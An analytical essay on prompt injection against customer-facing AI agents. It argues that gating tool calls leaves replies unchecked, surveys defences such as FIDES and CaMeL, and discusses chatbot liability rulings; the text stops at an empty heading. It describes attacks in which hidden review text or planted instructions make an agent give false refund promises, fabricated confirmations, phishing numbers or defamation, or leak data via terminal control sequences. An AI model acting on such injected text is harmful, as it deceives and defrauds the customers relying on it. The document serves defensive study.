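# What a manipulated AI model can still do by speech alone when its actions are restricted

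## Restricted actions and unrestricted speech

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses other software to carry out tasks, such as looking up an order, reading a web page or sending an email. Many companies use agents to serve customers. Some of the people who talk to an agent, or who write the pages it reads, try to manipulate it. Companies usually guard against this by restricting the agent's actions, but the agent can still talk to customers, who act on what it tells them. Without taking any forbidden action, a manipulated model can make promises on the company's behalf, confirm events that never happened, pass on a fraudster's telephone number, accuse a named person of a crime or talk a customer into a bad choice.

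### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the basic cycle runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a text, called the prompt, from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and feeds it to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that software do something. The program carries out any tool call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, but it always ends with a message to the user.

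*How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request and other code runs the operation. For example, a model can request that an email be sent, but a tool has to send it. The operator (the company that puts the model in front of users, as distinct from the developer that trained it) can therefore install a check between the request and its execution. The model's reply to the person it is talking to, whether text or voice, needs no execution and takes effect when somebody reads or hears it.

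### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers learned to prevent this with queries that mark the typed text as data, so the database can never interpret it as a command. Language models have no such marking. They receive the prompt as one stream of text and predict the next fragment from all of it, whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. A job applicant can hide a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the application, and the model may follow the instruction.

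Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides it by who the attacker is. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types the instructions into the conversation. In indirect injection, a third party plants them in a page, email or file that the model will later read, and the user is often the victim. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) described the indirect form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat.

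Whether a sentence is an injection depends on what the user asked for as well as on its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that tells the reader to send the finished report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has fallen for an injection if the user asked for a summary, but has done its task correctly if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions. The sentence is the same in both cases, so a filter that checks only the sentence cannot distinguish them.

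Developers do not expect training to eliminate the problem either. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), most known attacks on ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But the same post describes an attack email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked in half of the tests. An operator with thousands of customers has to assume that some attacks will succeed.

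### Gating

That assumption leads to gating, in which rules outside the model allow, block or send for approval each action the model requests. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for indirect injection, includes a defence of this kind. When the agent requests a tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values the model has supplied and the state of the session, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

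Operators can also build the restriction into the design. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, work through the options:

- Fewer tools. The model only picks from a short list of ready-made actions, such as fetching a link to the customer's last order.
- Narrow access. The agent gets the same rights as the user it serves, so a malicious user gains nothing from controlling it. Read-only access goes further and removes every tool that changes anything.
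- A fixed plan. The agent commits to a sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside material, and nothing it reads afterwards can add a step.
- Human approval. Someone confirms each sensitive action, at a price in speed and convenience, and tired reviewers may wave unsafe actions through.

Most of these measures work even when the model has been completely fooled. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a gate whose verdict does not depend on the model's reasoning. An agent compromised by prompt injection may attempt a prohibited action, but the gate refuses it. The paper compares this to an operating system, which cannot stop someone from tricking a user into starting a malicious program but does limit what the program can do once it runs. OpenAI's comparison is to a company that expects customers to lie to its support staff and therefore caps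 the refunds that any one employee can issue. The cap limits how much money the company can lose this way, but it does not affect what a misled employee tells the customer about a refund.

### The hotel assistant

Suppose a hotel puts a chatbot on its website. It can read reservations, hotel policies and guest reviews, but it cannot change a booking, move money or send messages. Of the case studies that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues present, the most similar is a tool that summarises product reviews for shoppers. It cannot buy anything, and they call it "not even an agent". They still find it open to attack, because a review can contain instructions to praise one product or criticise another.

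Someone now posts a review of the hotel with instructions hidden in page code that browsers do not display. Staff and guests see only a few lines about the breakfast. When a guest asks the assistant what other visitors thought of the hotel, the software fetches the whole review, and the model follows the hidden instructions.

Gating prevents several attacks here. The attacker cannot make the assistant cancel the guest's stay, refund a payment to a stranger's card or email the guest list to an outside address, because the assistant has no tool for any of these. If the hotel has also limited it to the signed-in guest's reservation, it cannot reveal anyone else's travel dates. Some chat windows automatically load images from web addresses in a reply, and an attacker can leak private data by having the model put it in such an address. This leak needs a separate fix, and the example assumes that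 the hotel has turned off automatic image loading.

The guest is still reading the replies, however. With every rule on its actions intact, the assistant could produce any of these:

- A false promise, which is a statement that the operator will do, or owes, something it has not agreed to: "Cancel tonight and the hotel will refund your whole stay."
- A fabricated confirmation, which is a statement that something has been done or checked when it has not: "I have moved your booking to Friday."
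- A phishing relay, in which the model passes on an attacker's link, telephone number or request for credentials as its own advice: "Your card was declined, so please ring our payments desk," with the attacker's number after it.
- Defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation: "The owner of the guesthouse next door has a conviction for stealing from guests."
- Persuasion, here in the attacker's interest: "With small children you would be much happier at the resort across the bay."

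If a manipulated AI model falsely tells a guest that they have a room on Friday, a guest who believes it will arrive to find no room. This can happen without anyone changing the booking system, so restricting the model's actions does not prevent it.

Speech here means everything the model says that reaches a person, both its replies and the wording of any message it is allowed to send. The hotel assistant sends no messages, but many agents do, and a fixed plan does not protect their wording. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then write to that one address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a step to the plan, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

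Researchers have begun to treat this kind of attack as its own category. Chang and colleagues distinguish "tool-selection manipulation", which changes which actions an agent takes, from "content-only manipulation", which leaves the sequence of actions unchanged and alters only what the agent says or passes along. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which describes a method for testing and improving agent safety, uses a similar category, "response manipulation", for attacks that control the final reply without any extra tool call. It lists these attacks under both direct and indirect injection.

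### Why "only text" can still be an act

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that saying something can be a way of acting. His argument weakens the case for ranking these harms below real damage because the assistant only talked. Philosophers had long treated statements as descriptions of fact, true or false, but Austin pointed to sentences that do something else. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet, and people also use words to name a ship or leave a watch to a brother in a will. Austin agreed with the saying that "our word is our bond", and held that a person who promises in bad faith has still promised.

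Austin then distinguished what a speaker does *in* saying something from what the speaker brings about *by* saying it. Promising, assuring, warning and criticising belong to the first group. Persuading and alarming belong to the second because they require an effect on the listener, whereas a warning is still a warning if the listener ignores it. The hotel assistant has promised a refund, confirmed a change or accused a neighbour once the guest understands its words, but it has steered a family to another resort only if the family goes. The phishing relay belongs to both groups, since it is advice in form and becomes theft if the guest follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* observes that one can perform a speech act without using a sentence such as "I promise", so the assistant needs no special formula for any of these acts.

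There is a serious objection to applying this to software. Austin insisted that the circumstances must be right, so only the person appointed to name a ship can name it. A chatbot holds no office, and a manipulated one is producing a stranger's words. The encyclopedia's example of words that fail to be an act is a sleeper who mumbles a promise to climb the Eiffel Tower, and one could argue that a manipulated chatbot is much like the sleeper. The comparison seems weak to me in one important respect.

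## Why rules on actions miss the reply

When a hotel chooses to let an AI assistant answer guests on its website, guests will naturally take the answers to come from the hotel. Yet gating systems tend to examine only what the model asks other software to do. Microsoft researchers have described one such system in enough detail to show exactly where the reply gets past it.

### The step without a check

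*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which restricts an agent's actions by tracking where its data came from. Each piece of data carries one label that marks it as trusted or untrusted and another that lists who may read it. Text that draws on both a trusted and an untrusted source counts as untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dora another, only Ben and Carl may read text that draws on both. Because nobody can trace exactly how a language model mixes the contents of its prompt, the model's output takes the combined label of everything in the prompt.

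A component called the planner decides what happens next. Each time round the loop it receives the latest message and returns one of three actions:

- Query the model. The program sends the conversation to the model and labels the answer.
- Call a tool. The program tests the call against a policy. If the call fails the test, the program does not run it. If it passes, the tool runs and the program labels the result.
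- Finish. The program returns the reply to the user with its label attached, and the loop ends.

Policies apply only to tool calls. Costa and colleagues give two examples. One policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if both the choice of tool and the values passed to it are trusted. The other allows a call that sends information out only if every recipient is allowed to read that information.

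Suppose the hotel assistant ran on this loop and a guest asked what other visitors thought of the hotel. The planner would request the reviews, and the policy would allow it because fetching reviews changes nothing. The reviews would come back labelled untrusted, and the model's answer would inherit the label. If the model then tried to call a refund tool, the policy would stop it. But the sentence "Cancel tonight and the hotel will refund your whole stay" would still go out through the finish step, correctly labelled untrusted but with its content unchecked.

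Costa and colleagues openly treat replies to the user as "inconsequential", and add that where this is wrong, the program can run the policy check on every action as soon as the planner returns it. This small code change would apply the policy to replies, but deciding what the policy should then require is much harder. The label records where a text came from, and an honest summary comes from the same untrusted reviews as a poisoned one, so a policy based on the label would have to block both or allow both.

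One of the paper's worked examples has this problem. A user asks about a Paris hotel's reviews and wants a room there if its rating is above 4. FIDES passes the reviews to a second model that has no tools, stores the summary where the planner cannot read it, and lets the planner see only a yes or no about the rating. The agent then books the room, but its final reply contains the name of a stored variable in place of the summary. Costa and colleagues note that the program can fill in the summary if untrusted text in the reply is acceptable. The user therefore receives either a placeholder or text that a hostile reviewer may have dictated.

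The same choice affects the headline result. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. With policies switched on, the benchmark's own scoring still recorded 3 successful injections against FIDES and 14 against a simpler planner. After inspecting the cases, the researchers reduced both numbers to zero by excluding attacks in which the policy had blocked the tool, actions that the policy deliberately permits, and attacks that only altered text. Their example of the last kind is an injection that makes the assistant say a particular place is gorgeous and well worth a visit. "We do not protect against such attacks," they write, because these neither change the planner's course nor leak data. They add that blocking such text could make the agent much less useful, and that an operator could instead show the user the text's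 untrusted label. The zero is sound for actions and leaks, but it does not measure whether the assistant told users the truth.

Rules on actions can miss some speech even when it is part of a tool call. FIDES can require that only trusted data determine whether the agent sends a message and to whom, while letting the text of the message draw on an untrusted web page. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to send a colleague a summary of three emails. The policy allows this, but one of the emails may contain an instruction to make the summary empty. If the agent obeys, the colleague would receive an authorised but empty message from the right sender.

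### What a fixed plan leaves open

A fixed plan has the same weakness. In the calendar example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an injection rewrites an email to the user's boss. The agent makes its plan before it reads the calendar, so it has to leave the body of the email blank and fill it in later with whatever it reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in a more elaborate design, in which the model writes a short program before it reads any outside material. One line of that program calls a model to format the calendar data, and the injection takes effect there.

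Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the fixed plan to control-flow integrity, a conventional security technique that keeps a program to its intended sequence of steps. The fixed plan does not ensure that the data passing through those steps is safe. An operator can add a further rule for some data. For example, the paper describes a file assistant whose plan contains only a search command and a move command. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and copy them to a public network drive, which a list of permitted destinations would prevent. Nobody can write a comparable list of permitted contents for an email meant to report whatever is in the calendar.

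An altered email can do serious damage inside a company. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker who controls an email assistant may want it to urge one of the user's coworkers to disregard an alert or approve a step that affects security. The coworker can approve such a step even though the assistant cannot. The researchers warn that exempting internal emails from human review, on the ground that no information leaves the organisation, would still prevent leaks but would let this message through.

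"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" includes two case studies with almost no actions to restrict. One is a chatbot that answers questions about medicines from the printed leaflets, and the other passes a doctor's diagnosis on to a patient in plain language. The leaflet chatbot could give an unlawful or incorrect answer, such as "No" to a question about nausea when the leaflet mentions a slight chance of it. The general principle behind the paper's designs covers such answers, because it requires that once an agent has read untrusted input, its outputs should not create risks further on, including harmful responses to a user. A fixed plan of actions does not meet this requirement.

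### Attacks that change only the content

Chang and colleagues call attacks of this kind "content-only manipulation." The term is part of a larger taxonomy, in which they classify prompt injections along nine dimensions with two categories each. They consider the user's task and the surrounding system as well as the injected text.

| Question about the attack | One category | The other category |
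|---|---|---|
| Does the system trust the source? | Untrusted source | Trusted source |
| Is the attack split across several inputs? | Single payload | Multiple payloads |
| Can the user see it? | Visible | Hidden |
| Could a person understand it if shown? | Directly | Only after decoding or translation |
| Does it wait for a condition? | Unconditional | Conditional |
| Does it try to change the agent's memory or settings? | No | Yes |
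| Does it concern the subject of the user's task? | Off-topic | On-topic |
| What does it try to change? | The choice of actions | Content only |
| What happens to the user's task? | Disrupted | Preserved |

Chang and colleagues treat the final response as an action, so an attack that alters only its wording counts as content-only. In their example, a user asks for a summary of an invoice, and an instruction planted in the invoice makes the agent report a total of $50 instead of $500. The agent still provides a summary as requested, so a check on its actions finds nothing wrong. If the attack also made the agent pay the invoice, they would classify it as an attack on the choice of actions. They point out that blocking the payment might still leave the false total in the summary.

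A check on the result could catch the invoice attack. The paper's rules count a falsified answer as disrupting the user's task, and a tester who knew the correct total would notice the error. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the correct answer alone and adding something to it. Chang and colleagues generated such a case, in which the user asks for the email addresses of everyone invited to a networking event. The injection tells the agent to add a sentence directing questions about cloud files to an outsider's address, and then to complete the task. The agent takes only the steps that the request called for and returns the right list of addresses, so checks on actions and completion both miss the attack. At the hotel, a guest could ask about breakfast and receive the correct hours followed by a false sentence about refunds.

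Existing tests cover this area thinly. Chang and colleagues applied their taxonomy to nine benchmarks and checked which pairs of properties occur together in at least one attack. The taxonomy's nine dimensions form 36 pairs, each with four possible combinations, for a total of 144. The benchmarks missed 19 of these (13.2 percent). They missed 15 (41.7 percent) of the 36 combinations drawn entirely from the right-hand column of the table, which lists properties that take extra work to construct or need extra system capabilities.

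These figures describe prompt injection as a whole, and they are lenient because one occurrence anywhere counts as coverage. For content-only attacks, Chang and colleagues report a weaker, qualitative finding that such attacks, like on-topic ones, are less represented outside a single benchmark built to study them. They could not tell which effect the attacks aimed at in two of the nine benchmarks, because the agents there work through generic clicks and keystrokes. Large benchmarks can also lack variety. One contains 208,095 distinct attacks on an email assistant, all organised around four scenarios.

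### Speech and action at the boundary

Content-only manipulation is broader than speech. It includes a changed amount in a payment request, which software will execute without anyone reading it. It also includes an attack on the macOS Terminal, the program in which Mac users type commands. In the attack Chang and colleagues describe, a user asks a command-line assistant about one customer in a spreadsheet. An instruction planted in a cell makes the model collect data from other rows and write it into its answer as a control sequence, a string of characters that a terminal executes instead of displaying. The terminal then looks up an internet address that contains the stolen data, and the lookup delivers the data to the attacker. The paper classifies the attack as content-only because the model only produced text.

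For deciding what gating can prevent, this attack is better counted as an action by other software, because the harm does not require a person to read the text and decide something. The terminal would leak the data even if the user never looked at the screen. The same is true of an image in a chat reply that the browser loads automatically. An operator can stop both by removing control sequences from the output and switching off automatic loading, without judging whether any statement is true. A changed payment is also an action, and a rule can check the amount against the order record.

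A link that the user has to click counts as speech, because the attack works only if the user believes the text around it. If another company's agent reads a message and obeys it, the message counts as an action, and that company can restrict what its agent does.

Some attacks fall between action and speech. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention a hijacked coding agent that is not allowed to download a malicious package. It instead writes code that depends on the package, so that the user might install it when the program fails to compile. Writing the code is an action, which a gate could inspect. But as with bad advice, the harm depends on a person acting on what the agent wrote.

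### How often such attacks succeed

Chang and colleagues took 40 AgentDojo office cases in which attacks never succeeded against a recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and had another model rewrite each attack to be content-only, on-topic and conditional. With no added defence, 7 of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5 percent) succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna. The rate was higher for older or smaller models, at 25 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and 45 percent for GPT-4o mini.

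The defences differed widely. MELON, which runs the agent again with the user's task masked and compares its behaviour, left the rate at 20 percent. Chang and colleagues explain that such tests are weak here because a conditional attack stays dormant if the test never meets its condition. PromptArmor uses a model to find and delete injected instructions before the agent reads them. It cut the rate to 7.5 percent, while the agent still completed 90 percent of the users' tasks. CaMeL, which separates planning from the handling of untrusted data and checks tool calls against policies, had the lowest rate, 2.5 percent. This is evidence that gates can help against altered content. But the agent completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks under CaMeL, and an agent that completes so few may give an attacker less to alter.

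A larger experiment from Amazon found that a policy on tool calls made almost no difference. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, built 90 cases in which an outsider tampers with a task that the agent is already carrying out. In one case, a buyer wants a refund for a damaged item. The agent is instructed to use the amount in the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence for $1,074.99. Across five models, the attacks succeeded 17.0 percent of the time with no defence and 15.4 percent with the policy. They mostly used the tools that the task required and changed the values passed to them. In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm lay in free-form content such as the body of an email, which such policies generally don't restrict.

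Both experiments show that an attacker can change content while leaving the expected actions in place. Their rates combine altered wording with altered amounts and recipients, so they do not measure attacks on the reply alone, or the chance that a given poisoned review will put a false promise in front of a guest. The first experiment also had only 40 cases, so one attack more or less moves a rate by 2.5 points.

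### Does the harm really pass the gate?

The argument that it does can be stated briefly:

- A useful reply needs free text.
- What the model has read can steer free text.
- The person who reads the reply can do things that the model cannot.
- An attacker can therefore cause harm through the reader that the gate prevents the model from causing directly.

The claim about free text holds for some questions but not others. A hotel can answer "When is check-out?" with a sentence its staff wrote in advance, but an assistant that tells people what guests thought of the rooms has to read what those guests wrote. Costa and colleagues' sorting of the AgentDojo tasks gives a rough idea of the proportions. The agent could do 47.5 percent of the office tasks without any model reading untrusted text. It could do about 19 percent of the banking tasks and of the messaging tasks this way, and none of the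 travel tasks, which depend on material such as reviews. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, found that many defences score well by suppressing outside material but fail on tasks in which the agent has to rely on it.

The success rates above support the claim that steering can happen, but not that it will, since most of the attacks on recent models failed. However, an attacker who plants one review gets a new attempt with every guest whose question causes the software to fetch it. The review doesn't have to contain a command. Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks phrased as claims, such as a statement that company policy adds repair costs to refunds. With a defence that detects and removes injected text, the success rate fell to 2.4 percent for attacks that directly stated the attacker's goal, but was still 12.1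 percent for attacks that misstated the current facts.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish manipulation from ordinary falsehood by the authority of the source. If a guest falsely writes in a review that the room was cold, that is misinformation, because guests are the right people to ask about their rooms. If a reviewer writes that the hotel refunds cancellations up to the last night, the reviewer is trying to settle something that only the hotel may decide. They would call this an injection even though it contains no instruction. The distinction is useful because an operator can tell software which source settles which question, but it does not help when the right source makes a false claim, as the guest did about the cold room.

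A guest who reads a model's reply can pay by card, cancel a flight or ring a number, but can also doubt the message, check the booking page or call the front desk. An attack through speech is less certain than one through a tool, since somebody has to believe it. But gating often depends on the same human judgement, because many gates send sensitive actions to a person for approval. Costa and colleagues warn that such requests can enable social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a person into giving access. If a manipulated model writes the explanation for the request, that text can persuade the person to approve a restricted action.

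Any gate that checks only tool calls will miss a false statement in the model's reply. An operator could check replies too, but that check would have to tell true statements from false ones, which labels on data cannot do. Zhang and colleagues make this point about FIDES and CaMeL, whose rules control where data may flow but do not by themselves establish that the data is true.

### The comparison with published text

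Someone who builds gates could accept all of this and still deny that it is a fault. On this view, gating has succeeded once the attacker can no longer move money or steal data, and the remaining risk is the one people run whenever they read anything. A web browser stops a page from reading the user's files but doesn't check whether the page is true, and nobody calls the browser insecure for that. Guests could already read false reviews before hotels had chatbots. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say something similar about a product recommender that processes each review separately. A malicious review can still promote the product it reviews, but its writer could have achieved the same with a favourable review and no injection. Checking every reply for truth would also make the chatbot much less useful and hold it to a standard that no other medium has to meet.

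Much of this is right. It would be unfair to judge FIDES by a promise its designers expressly declined to make, and an attacker who can only talk is much less dangerous than one who can also make payments.

A claim in an assistant's reply reaches the reader differently from the same claim in published text. A review appears under a stranger's name, next to other reviews that may contradict it. When the hotel's assistant repeats the claim, the guest reads it as the hotel's answer to a question about their own booking. If the guest is unsure and asks whether the offer applies to a family room, a manipulated model can say yes, while a published review can't respond. These differences give the guest more reason to believe the claim, but measuring how much more would require experiments on people.

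They also make the falsehood harder to find. The hotel can read its reviews and remove a fraudulent one, and other guests can dispute it. But in the taxonomy of Chang and colleagues, an injection can be both hidden and conditional. Staff who read the review page would not see a hidden instruction, and if it took effect only when somebody asked about cancelling, a tester who asked the assistant about breakfast would get a correct answer.

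## When a company answers for what its chatbot says

A hotel may not find out that its chatbot has been promising refunds until a guest asks for one. Whether the hotel has to pay depends on what the chatbot said, what the guest did because of it, and which country's law applies. The disputes below all arose from ordinary chatbot errors, not attacks. The customers were honest, which puts them in a far stronger position than someone who tricked a chatbot into a promise.

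### Three kinds of false promise

The law treats at least three kinds of false promise differently, and a customer has to prove different things about each:

- Misstating an existing policy. "Our policy is to refund any booking cancelled before midnight," says the assistant, when the hotel refunds none. The guest usually has to show that the hotel was careless and that believing the statement cost them money.
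- Making an offer. "Cancel tonight and we will give you back 80 percent." Here the assistant proposes a new deal. If it has the power to do so and the guest accepts in time, the hotel has made a contract and must keep it.
- Promising compensation. "If I am wrong about this, the hotel will pay you $10,000." The guest has to show that the hotel meant to be bound, or reasonably appeared to. In common-law countries such as England and Canada, the guest generally must also have given something in return.

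The difference affects how much the company owes. Suppose a guest has paid $600 for a nonrefundable hotel stay and cancels because the hotel's assistant misstated the refund policy. If the guest would otherwise have come, the false statement cost them a $600 stay. If a storm had already grounded their flight, they would have lost the $600 anyway, so the false statement caused no loss. But if the assistant had made a binding offer of a full refund, the hotel would owe $600 in both cases.

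Real sentences are often ambiguous. "Cancel tonight and the hotel will refund your whole stay" could describe a rule or propose a deal, and the guest has no reason to wonder which.

### Air Canada's bereavement fares

The best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), concerns a misstated policy. It came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that anyone who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form.

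The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another page of the site, where Air Canada stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the journey. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought a flight out for $794.98 and, a few days later, a flight back for $845.38 (all amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). Moffatt had also phoned the airline, and an employee had said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. The evidence did not show whether that employee mentioned claiming the reduced fare after the journey.

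Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, well within the 90 days. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link and would not pay. Moffatt then claimed $880 at the tribunal, without naming any legal ground.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member, treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. This is a false statement made without reasonable care, by someone who owed care, that causes loss to a person who reasonably relied on it. It has five elements, and Rivers found all of them:

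- Duty of care. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was selling a service to a consumer.
- A false or misleading statement. The chatbot's answer conflicted with the policy on the linked page.
- Carelessness. The airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
- Reasonable reliance. Moffatt believed the answer, and had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
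- Loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare. Their behaviour fitted this, since they had asked about the discount beforehand and then pursued it exactly as the chatbot described.

Air Canada argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

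The airline also argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The first phrase is Rivers's paraphrase, although later summaries often attribute it to the airline. Rivers rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on that website, whether a customer read it on a static page or in a chat.

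Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. But the fare components in the decision give damages of $670.88, because two of its additions are each wrong by $10.

The stated aim of the damages was to put Moffatt where they would have been without the false statement, not to enforce the chatbot's promise. The damages roughly match the discount the chatbot described, probably because a customer who knew the real rule could have asked for the lower fare before flying. If the chatbot had instead invented a free upgrade and Moffatt had spent nothing because of it, Moffatt would have recovered nothing for negligent misrepresentation.

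### How much the Air Canada ruling settles

The decision is short, and it does not bind other courts. Neither side had a lawyer. Moffatt appeared without a representative, and an employee appeared for the airline. A few days after the ruling, academic lawyers discussed it on a mailing list, where Steve Hedley described the problem as "only rather superficially analyzed". Daly, Allan and Low (2024) replied to him in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Paul Daly pointed out that the tribunal's general rule is against representation by lawyers, which may explain why such a large company made such thin arguments.

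Not all of them thought the result was wrong. Kelvin Low wrote that the passage on responsibility "must be correct", because a company may use whatever technology it likes to make statements but should expect to be liable for false ones. Barry Allan wondered whether the airline was thinking of defamation cases in which courts held that Google was not responsible for search results that no human had reviewed. If so, the airline never developed the argument.

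The tribunal's finding that Air Canada was negligent is the least explained part of its decision. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that it gave so little of its reasoning on this point. A false answer does not by itself prove negligence, since a careful company can also make mistakes. Air Canada could have described how it built and tested the chatbot and argued that the error was reasonable, but it gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot.

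The airline also relied on its tariff, the published terms on which it carries passengers, but did not file the relevant part. Rivers therefore held that it had not proved any defence based on the contract. A company that does file its terms might do better, although Low doubted whether a clause limiting the agreement to its written terms would survive a challenge by a Canadian consumer. Sookman also observes that Air Canada does not seem to have relied on any website terms that disclaimed liability for the chatbot.

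It is unclear whether the case involved AI. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* presents it as the leading example of a chatbot hallucination, a false statement that a model generates because it sounds plausible. But Sookman later added a note citing a report by the Canadian Bar Association's magazine that Air Canada had not built the chatbot with AI. If so, somebody at the airline probably wrote or approved the false answer, and the ruling applies an old rule to a familiar kind of software.

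That rule has a long history. In 1972 a US appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its pre-programmed computer had issued. Sookman also quotes a British Columbia judge who wrote, in a later case about a property website, that automating an action does not avoid liability for it. The judge reasoned that a program has no will of its own, so the intention comes from the people who program and use it. This reasoning fits a language model less well than it fits a computer that follows fixed instructions, because nobody at the company chose the sentence that the customer read.

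### A promise of 100,000 yuan

浙江法治报 (2026), a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province, reports on a Chinese court case about a language model that guaranteed its own answer. On 29 June 2025, a man asked a general-purpose AI app about applying to a college, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted that the campus was real and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After he showed it admissions information from the college's own website, the app admitted the error and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court.

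He took the suggestion and claimed 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the app. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026, but the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment was in force.

CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, gives three reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

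- An AI system is not a legal person in China, so it cannot itself express an intention with legal effect.
- The app was not the company's agent, representative or messenger. There was also no evidence that the company had used it as a programmed tool to convey a decision to pay.
- The man could not reasonably rely on the promise as a commitment by the company, because the output of such models is uncertain.

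The last two reasons leave some room for a different outcome in other cases. The Hangzhou reasoning protects a company whose model produces a commitment that nobody there had decided to make. It does not obviously protect a retailer that sets its chatbot to offer every customer a ten percent discount, because the chatbot is conveying a decision the retailer made.

The court also had to decide whether the false campus fell under ordinary fault liability or the strict liability that applies to defective products, where a manufacturer may have to pay even if it was careful. It chose fault liability. It classified the app as a service rather than a product because generated text has no stable quality standard that an inspector could check, and it thought strict liability would burden providers too heavily and hold back the technology.

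The man therefore had to show that the company had been careless. Chinese rules require a provider to control illegal content strictly, but only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The court asked whether the company had warned users clearly and used the industry's normal technical safeguards. It found notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. The company had also completed the required national security filings and produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. Stricter duties would apply to a service for medical or psychological advice.

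According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court also found no actual harm, because the false information had not affected the man's later decisions. That is easy to believe, given his own objections.

### Where the two rulings differ

Much of the difference between the Canadian and Chinese outcomes comes from the facts of the cases, so the outcomes alone don't show that a company must answer for its chatbot in Canada but not in China.

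| | Air Canada | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the false statement | The airline's own policy | Another institution's campus |
| Kind of chatbot | Customer service on a seller's website | General-purpose app |
| What the user did | Bought two flights | Disputed the answer, then sued |
| Loss | $650.88 (Canadian) | None shown |
| Company's evidence of care | None | Warnings, filings and safeguards |

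The Hangzhou user would probably have lost before the British Columbia tribunal, because he did not rely on the app's false claim about a campus and suffered no loss from it. It is harder to judge whether Moffatt would have won in Hangzhou. He had a real loss, and Air Canada offered no evidence that it had taken care. The Chinese court excused the app's provider partly because a general chatbot receives unpredictable questions on every subject, so its provider cannot check every answer. An airline chatbot that answers questions about the airline's own fares has far fewer facts to get right.

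The rulings also concerned different questions. Rivers decided that Air Canada was responsible for inaccurate information on its website, and did not have to decide whether the airline had promised Moffatt anything. The Hangzhou court decided that the company had not promised to pay, and then considered the inaccurate information under the ordinary law of fault. A court could consistently hold both that a chatbot's statements cannot create a new debt for a company and that the company must pay for losses caused by careless misinformation.

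The two rulings still differ somewhat in law. Rivers expected the website to be accurate and gave little weight to the correct page one click away. The Hangzhou court gave considerable weight to general warnings that the app could be wrong. It also examined what the company had done to prevent errors, whereas Rivers found Air Canada careless without any evidence of how it had built or tested its chatbot. An airline with prominent warnings and good test records might therefore win in Hangzhou on Moffatt's facts. It might also do better in British Columbia than Air Canada did, but Rivers didn't say how much such evidence would count.

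### What English law would ask

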